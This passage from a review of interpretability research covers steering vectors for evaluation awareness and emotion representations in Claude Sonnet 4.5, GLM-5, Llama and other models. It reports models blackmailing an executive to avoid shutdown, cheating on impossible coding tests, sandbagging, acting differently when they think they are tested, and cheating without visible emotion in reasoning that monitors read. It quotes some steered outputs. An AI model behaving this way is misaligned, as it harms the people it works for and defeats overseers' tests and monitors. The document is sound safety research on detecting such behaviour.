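Anthropic reasonably concludes that Sonnet 4.5's behaviour had improved partly for reasons other than awareness of being tested, since otherwise steering should have brought its rate of research sabotage much closer to the older model's. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering. Almost every vector stopped it from mentioning tests, and some made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

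The researchers also steered the model during long conversations with an automated auditor, another model that invents scenarios as it goes. The feature for fake or suspicious content and the vector for fictional or real scenarios both increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The largest effects were well outside the range seen with random features. In one scenario, the steered model trained a system on personal data marked "do not use", and noted that this broke the rules. Mostly, though, it went along with harmful instructions and leading situations, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

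### Belief, mention or caution

Anthropic offers two explanations for why some vectors changed the model's behaviour and others changed only what it said. Some vectors may help the model recognise a test, while others help it talk about one. Alternatively, some vectors may mix awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting them removes both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because the contrast prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the text that activates the features isn't about ethics. This evidence is weak, because the labels of Anthropic's 29 features were poor predictors of their effects.

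A simpler possibility is that the vectors had different strengths. The researchers scaled all the features to the same length but multiplied the contrast vectors by a fixed number, which left them with different lengths. The random features therefore aren't a matched control for the contrast vectors.

Subtracting a vector could remove the model's belief that it is in a test, its tendency to mention that belief, or its caution in general. These would have different effects:

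| What the vector removes | Mentions of testing | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief | Fall | Rises to the level in ordinary use | Unchanged |
| The mention | Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Caution in general | Fall | Rises | Rises |

The audit measured the first two effects, but those measurements can't show whether the model lost its belief that it was being tested or lost its caution. To tell these apart, researchers would have to subtract the vector in situations where nothing suggests a test. The middle row may also be too simple, because writing "this is a test" may prompt the model to behave well.

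The feature for fake or suspicious content could plausibly represent suspicion of any kind, which a model also needs outside tests, for example to notice that an email claiming to be from the finance director is a scam. Subtracting the feature would then make the model more gullible, which would fit its willingness to go along with bad instructions. Vectors unrelated to testing, such as those for emotions, can also change this model's behaviour.

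Anthropic tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour without steering. The researchers sampled ten replies to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they explain little of why it misbehaves in some replies and not others.

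In a later replication, researchers at UK AISI steered GLM-5, an open model, in a test that gives it a reason to blackmail someone. They also built control vectors from contrast pairs unrelated to testing, such as pairs about where a book is placed. These vectors are a stricter control than random features because they come from the same procedure as the vectors under test. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that they changed the rate of blackmail as much as the awareness vectors did. If the same were true of Sonnet 4.5, the contrast vectors' effect on misbehaviour would be weak evidence about awareness.

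But the result may not apply to other models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card in which one steering vector had a substantially larger effect than the other vectors or random controls. That comparison doesn't include vectors from unrelated contrast pairs, so it doesn't answer the main question from GLM-5.

### A model with a known answer

Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside a test, so there is nothing to compare the 8–9% with. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by training an open model to behave differently in tests and in deployment. They did this partly with synthetic documents, which are texts that researchers invent, usually with another model's help, to teach a model something specific. Because they knew how the model should behave when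 deployed, they could check whether steering produced that behaviour or some other change.

Their vector came from 16 contrast pairs. One half of each pair contained a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other a phrase such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Both halves say who the model is talking to, so the effect of including such a statement should largely cancel out. This is an advantage over one of Anthropic's contrast vectors, which came from comparing a statement about testing with no statement at all.

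A trained model of this kind is a good test of the method, but it can't show that a vector will work on test awareness that developed unintentionally. A habit that researchers trained in may depend on a simpler signal than the many small clues that make a honeypot look artificial. The deployed behaviour also has to be something that a loss of caution wouldn't produce, because otherwise a vector that made the model careless would pass the test too.

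### Recognising, mentioning and acting

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, rebuilt this vector in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They first used it as a probe to separate real user conversations from questions in MASK, the honesty benchmark. At the best layer, its AUC was above 0.7 in every model. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic and style, which may account for some of this accuracy.

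Each model then answered 1,000 MASK questions three times, and another model scored the answers from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). At least 93.9% of the answers from every model scored 0. The probe's reading was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test. Correlations were below 0.19, and in four of the six models the probe did no better than random directions. Models seem to mention tests rarely in other settings too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports rates near zero for most open models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave.

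Yet adding the vector did change what the models said. Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the average score by about 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Pushing them towards "real user" had little effect, since the scores were already close to zero. So the direction is enough to make at least some models talk about tests, but Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether it also made them behave better or worse.

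Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also studied behaviour, in 37 open models. They first asked the models whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Instruction tuning improved the scores much more reliably than model size did.

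Much of this ability came from recognising the format of the prompt. In a second set of prompts, some benchmark-style questions came from ordinary use and some casual messages came from tests. The best AUC fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly below chance. Llama had been labelling anything that looked like a benchmark question as a test.

Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures across the models, including how well each model recognised tests, how well a probe could detect them from its activations, and how much rewording affected its answers. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Models that recognised tests better tended to be less affected when a harmful request was reframed, for example as hypothetical (ρ = −0.79). Evaluation awareness therefore seems to be several abilities, and a model that scores high on one may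 score low on another. However, the measures differ in quality, and noisy measures of a single ability would also correlate weakly.

Steering one layer at a time had a negligible effect, changing the AUC for recognising tests by no more than 0.017 in two Qwen models and one Gemma model. Steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B together lowered the AUC by up to 0.123, while random vectors had no such effect. This suggests that the earlier failures may have come from steering too few layers, but the difference could also be due to the change of model.

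The effect on safety was the opposite of what the Sonnet audit would suggest. Steering Llama towards "evaluation" raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered it by about 7.5 points. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also found that the size and direction of such steering's effect on safety vary between models. Llama may associate tests with hypothetical situations in which nobody gets hurt, while Sonnet associates them with being judged. An evaluator who subtracts an awareness vector can't assume that any change in behaviour will be for the worse.

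Prompting results give another reason to separate awareness of being tested from caution. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Drawing attention to the situation either way may make models more cautious. A vector built by comparing prompts that say "you are being tested" with prompts that have no statement about the situation could therefore capture this general caution as well as awareness of the test.

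Awareness may also be unrelated to some of the behaviour that evaluators worry about. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* (2026) looks at sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the awareness direction from one layer separated new test and deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.898, even when their format was the same. But steering along it changed the sandbagging model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, no more than steering along 24 random directions did. This is weak evidence about a model that decides to sandbag by itself. The prompt told this model to sandbag, so it had no reason to stop when it no longer believed it was being tested, and the steering was also very gentle.

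### Turning activations into text

All of these methods need a researcher to decide in advance what awareness looks like. A newer method, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes an activation in ordinary English instead. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation, h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. The researchers train both to make the error small:

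share of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

A second copy that ignored the text and always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the copies on summaries of ordinary text. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French. This lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

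The explanations still contain many false details. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, included a source that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme and statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so the researchers read the explanations mainly for themes.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In the transcript the researchers examined, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the text decoded from its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

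To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 random tokens from each reply and used another model to search the resulting explanations for references to being tested. They counted a reply as aware if any explanation contained one. By this measure, more than 5% of replies were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's replies never mentioned a test. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the figure as 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

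The counting rule makes small errors add up. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned testing by mistake, about 5% of replies would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The rule can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the decoded rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

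To check the measure, the researchers added a vector representing testing to the model's activations, which raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector lowered it. This check is partly circular, because a method that reads activations may detect a concept that was just added to them, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. Rewriting the prompts provides better evidence. When the researchers made the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab, the measure fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

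Recognising a benchmark is different from believing that one is being tested. Some explanations counted as showing test awareness mention only a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of hard science questions). A model could recognise the style and still assume that a student had pasted the question in.

The method can also help test whether an unstated belief affects behaviour. In a toy experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the decoded text so that even numbers brought a penalty, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector. The edit changed only the description of the reward, so the original text had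 probably captured something that influenced the choice. A similar edit, from "this is a test" to "this is a real request", might separate belief from caution better than a contrast vector does.

### The case for simple methods

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used the Sonnet audit as its leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argues that researchers should start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. In the audit, the problem was that an alignment test had stopped working, and the task was to stop the model from reacting to it as a test. The team writes that a vector from a single pair of prompts did best, and that sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. Using the vector did not require knowing how Sonnet recognises a test.

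The team's own experience supports this. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but learned little from this about what they were good for. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it found that probes built on autoencoder features mostly generalised no better than ordinary ones. It still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which is how the Sonnet audit first used them.

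The comparison between contrast vectors and autoencoder features is less decisive than the team suggests. The two had different lengths, and a feature was one of the two most effective vectors in the long conversations. But the contrast vectors only need to do as well as the features to be the better choice, because setting one up takes two sentences, while the features require training a large autoencoder.

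It is harder to judge whether the steering succeeded. The team describes it as "revealing" that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned about 8% of the time, but this is true only if the vector removed the model's belief that it was being tested and nothing else. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and so have caused the behaviour itself. The team doubts that this happened but calls it an important confounder to check for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's post, makes the related objection that the approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a task has stopped tracking the goal behind it. A vector that made Sonnet careless could have produced the same 8% and would have counted as a success on the task.

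Anthropic doesn't know how awareness of being tested changes Sonnet's behaviour. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic suggests tracing the circuit to find out. The pragmatic approach would allow this, because it permits more complicated methods once simple ones have failed, and subtracting a contrast vector has so far failed to show whether the model lost its belief that it was being tested or its caution.

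## Desperation and other emotion representations

Like awareness of being tested, representations of emotions affect how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves in alignment tests. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) describes directions in the model for 171 emotions. Steering along the direction for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks. Most researchers in the earlier cases looked for a direction behind a single trait, but the desperation direction changes several behaviours. Anthropic says the results do not show whether the model feels anything.

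### From stories to vectors

The vectors came from short stories that Sonnet 4.5 wrote. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the method and repeats it on another model. For each of 171 emotions, Sonnet wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. A character in each story experiences the emotion, but the text must not name it. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion is usually clear. Each emotion's vector is the difference between its mean activation and the mean over all 171 emotions.

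The stories for each emotion cover the same topics, so differences in topic should largely cancel. The "desperate" vector should contain what sets desperation apart from other emotions, because the baseline is not neutral text.

To remove unrelated content from the vectors, the researchers also ran emotionally neutral conversations through the model. They found the main directions along which the model's activations varied across these conversations, selected enough of them to cover half of the variance, and removed those directions from each vector, as in ablation. This removes only what varies in neutral conversations. Suppose a "desperate" vector is (3, 2, 4), where the numbers stand for desperation, deadlines and style of dialogue. If the neutral conversations differ only in style, the cleaned vector is (3, 2, 0), which still contains the deadlines.

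### Checks on new text

Anthropic ran the vectors over a large collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In a better-controlled check, the researchers used a prompt in which a user says how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors can't simply be tracking emotional vocabulary. However, a vector that represented danger instead of fear would give the same result.

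The vectors also affected which activities the model preferred. The researchers offered it pairs from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Adding such a vector while it read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

The readings reflect whichever emotion matters most for the current text rather than a lasting mood, so they follow a character's emotions while the model writes a story. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors for early signs of misbehaviour, but such a monitor could also raise an alarm when the model reads an email from a desperate person.

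### Blackmail and impossible tasks

The blackmail experiment used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version rarely blackmails. In the scenario, which resembles the one about Kyle in the Opus 4.6 test, an email assistant learns that the executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. Without steering, the snapshot chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

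In the second experiment, the model faced coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The reading for "desperate" rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

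The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" are good evidence that the content of the vectors matters. In the blackmail test on GLM-5, vectors from unrelated contrast pairs changed the results as much as the awareness vectors did. Here, two vectors built in the same way moved the results in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as general disruption. But the researchers focused on "desperate" after seeing interesting readings in the blackmail scenario. With 171 vectors, some will stand out by chance, so the similar result on the coding tasks is important.

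### Cheating without visible emotion

The model's written reasoning depended on how the researchers induced the cheating. When they subtracted "calm", the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebrated with "YES! ALL TESTS PASSED!" Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion.

This is a problem for the usual way of evaluating trait vectors, in which a judge model rates the steered text. A judge looking for desperation would probably have given high ratings when the researchers subtracted "calm" and might have given low ones when they added "desperate". A researcher who relied on those ratings could have discarded the "desperate" vector. Conversely, the forgiveness vector in the money games made the model sound more forgiving but send less money.

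A monitor that searches the written reasoning for signs of distress would also miss the cases where the reasoning sounds calm, although a monitor that checks the code for shortcuts might still catch them. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion could make this problem worse, because the model might learn to hide the underlying representations rather than lose them.

### Rebuilding the vectors in open models

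Two studies have rebuilt the vectors in open models. Both tested whether the vectors are arranged as psychologists arrange emotions, with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) as the main dimension and arousal (how activating it is) as the second. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller chat models and far fewer stories. The table shows how closely the two main dimensions of the vectors matched human ratings.

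| Model | Stories per emotion | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B | 9 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.21 to 0.41 |

The ranges in the last two rows show the best layer's result for stories written by Apertus and by Gemma. The valence results were similar for both sets, but the correlation with arousal was about twice as high with Gemma's stories. The vectors therefore depend partly on which model wrote the stories. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated even in Gemma 2, because it was reliably the second dimension only in later layers and with all 171 emotions.

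The match with human psychology is also weaker evidence of an internal state than it seems. Hollowell built another set of vectors from the token embeddings, which represent each token before the first layer processes it. Embeddings contain no information about context, yet the cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was already 0.960, and the main dimension had a correlation of 0.48 with valence. Much of the arrangement therefore comes from the words in the stories. Arousal was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 at this stage.

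Gemma's "desperate" vector also did poorly on new text. Most of the passages with the highest readings contained no relevant emotion, and one came from a patent for a combustion engine. The peaks fell on words such as "don't" and "couldn't" or on citations. Across all the emotions, 52.6% of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a function word or a blank space. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, about 66% of the time, so the vectors contain some information about meaning. Anthropic's vectors may be cleaner, since Claude is a different model.

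Both studies support the claim that language models represent emotions in similar ways. Neither study steered its models, so they don't support the claim that a desperation vector makes models cheat.

### What the "desperate" vector contains

Stories about desperate people probably share more than the emotion. Many will include a deadline, a threat and few good options, and some will end with the character breaking a rule. The vector could represent desperation, urgency or a familiar plot, and any of these might lead to blackmail and cheating. The readings on the coding tasks don't distinguish between these possibilities, because each failed attempt adds to the pressure and also advances the plot.

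The desperation vector could also represent something closer to a belief that no honest solution exists, which would explain why the model sometimes cheated calmly. A researcher could test this by adding the vector while the model works on tasks it can solve. If the vector represents that belief, the model should call those tasks impossible and cheat on them. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a LessWrong post, argues more generally that human words for emotions may misdescribe what such vectors do, with cheating on tests as its example.

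Related emotions provide some evidence that the "desperate" vector contains something more specific than unpleasant agitation, which desperation shares with anger and nervousness. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. If unpleasant agitation were enough to cause blackmail, subtracting "nervous" should have reduced it.

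The result for anger also shows why researchers shouldn't measure a state by a single behaviour. An employee who was angry enough might, like the model, expose the affair, so the vector may have made the model act steadily angrier even though blackmail did not rise steadily.

Steering with closer neighbours of "desperate" would be more informative. Anthropic's list includes "trapped", "stuck", "panicked" and "stressed". If "stuck" increased cheating as much as "desperate" did, the effect would probably come from the situation rather than the emotion. Some neighbours are too similar for this test. In Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, so steering with one is almost the same as steering with the other.

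Stories that separate urgency from desperation would also help. Some could show a team enjoying the last minute of a quiz, and others someone who spends years begging for forgiveness with no deadline. Comparing the resulting vectors on the coding tasks would show which element matters. Another approach, from *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is to give the model texts without emotion words and guide it to express different emotions in response. This removes the plot from the contrast, but the model still has to be told which emotion to express, so the vectors could pick up wording and role-playing, as persona vectors can.

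### Arousal, refusal and sycophancy

A broader dimension of emotion can also affect several traits. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used labelled texts to build vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models. They then used the models' own ratings of the emotions to combine the vectors' main directions into one axis for valence and one for arousal. The table shows the results of steering Llama along the arousal axis.

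| Arousal steering | Harmful requests refused | Political answers that matched the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 61% |
| None | 86.5% | 78% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 84% |

Raising arousal made the model more likely to answer harmful requests and to agree with the user, while random directions had almost no effect on either behaviour. A developer who lowered arousal to reduce sycophancy would therefore also get more refusals, including refusals of harmless requests. At a strength of −0.45, Llama refused 86% of one set of harmless requests, up from 20%, though much of the text at that strength was abnormal.

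It is less certain that the axis represents arousal. Moving along it made the model's writing more intense without changing how positive it was. But Sun and colleagues found that the axis had a correlation of at most 0.23 with human ratings of 44,728 words, compared with 0.71 for the valence axis.

They suggest the steering works through particular words. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies, and raising arousal made words typical of refusal less likely. To test this, they froze the scores of 21 words typical of refusal or compliance at their values from the start of each reply. This cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0% without steering, and from 90.0% to 44.0% with slight steering towards low arousal. Freezing the scores of 21 random words made no difference.

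Refusal clearly depends on these words, but Sun and colleagues go too far in concluding that the effect of steering also collapses. Steering raised the refusal rate by 3.5 points when the scores could change and by 18 points when they were frozen. The frozen scores probably came from the steered model, so steering could still have acted through them, but the experiment can't show that it acted only through them.

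The cheating in Sonnet 4.5 would be harder to explain this way. A model's first few words can commit it to refusing, but to exploit a pattern in a set of tests, the model has to find the pattern and write code that depends on it.
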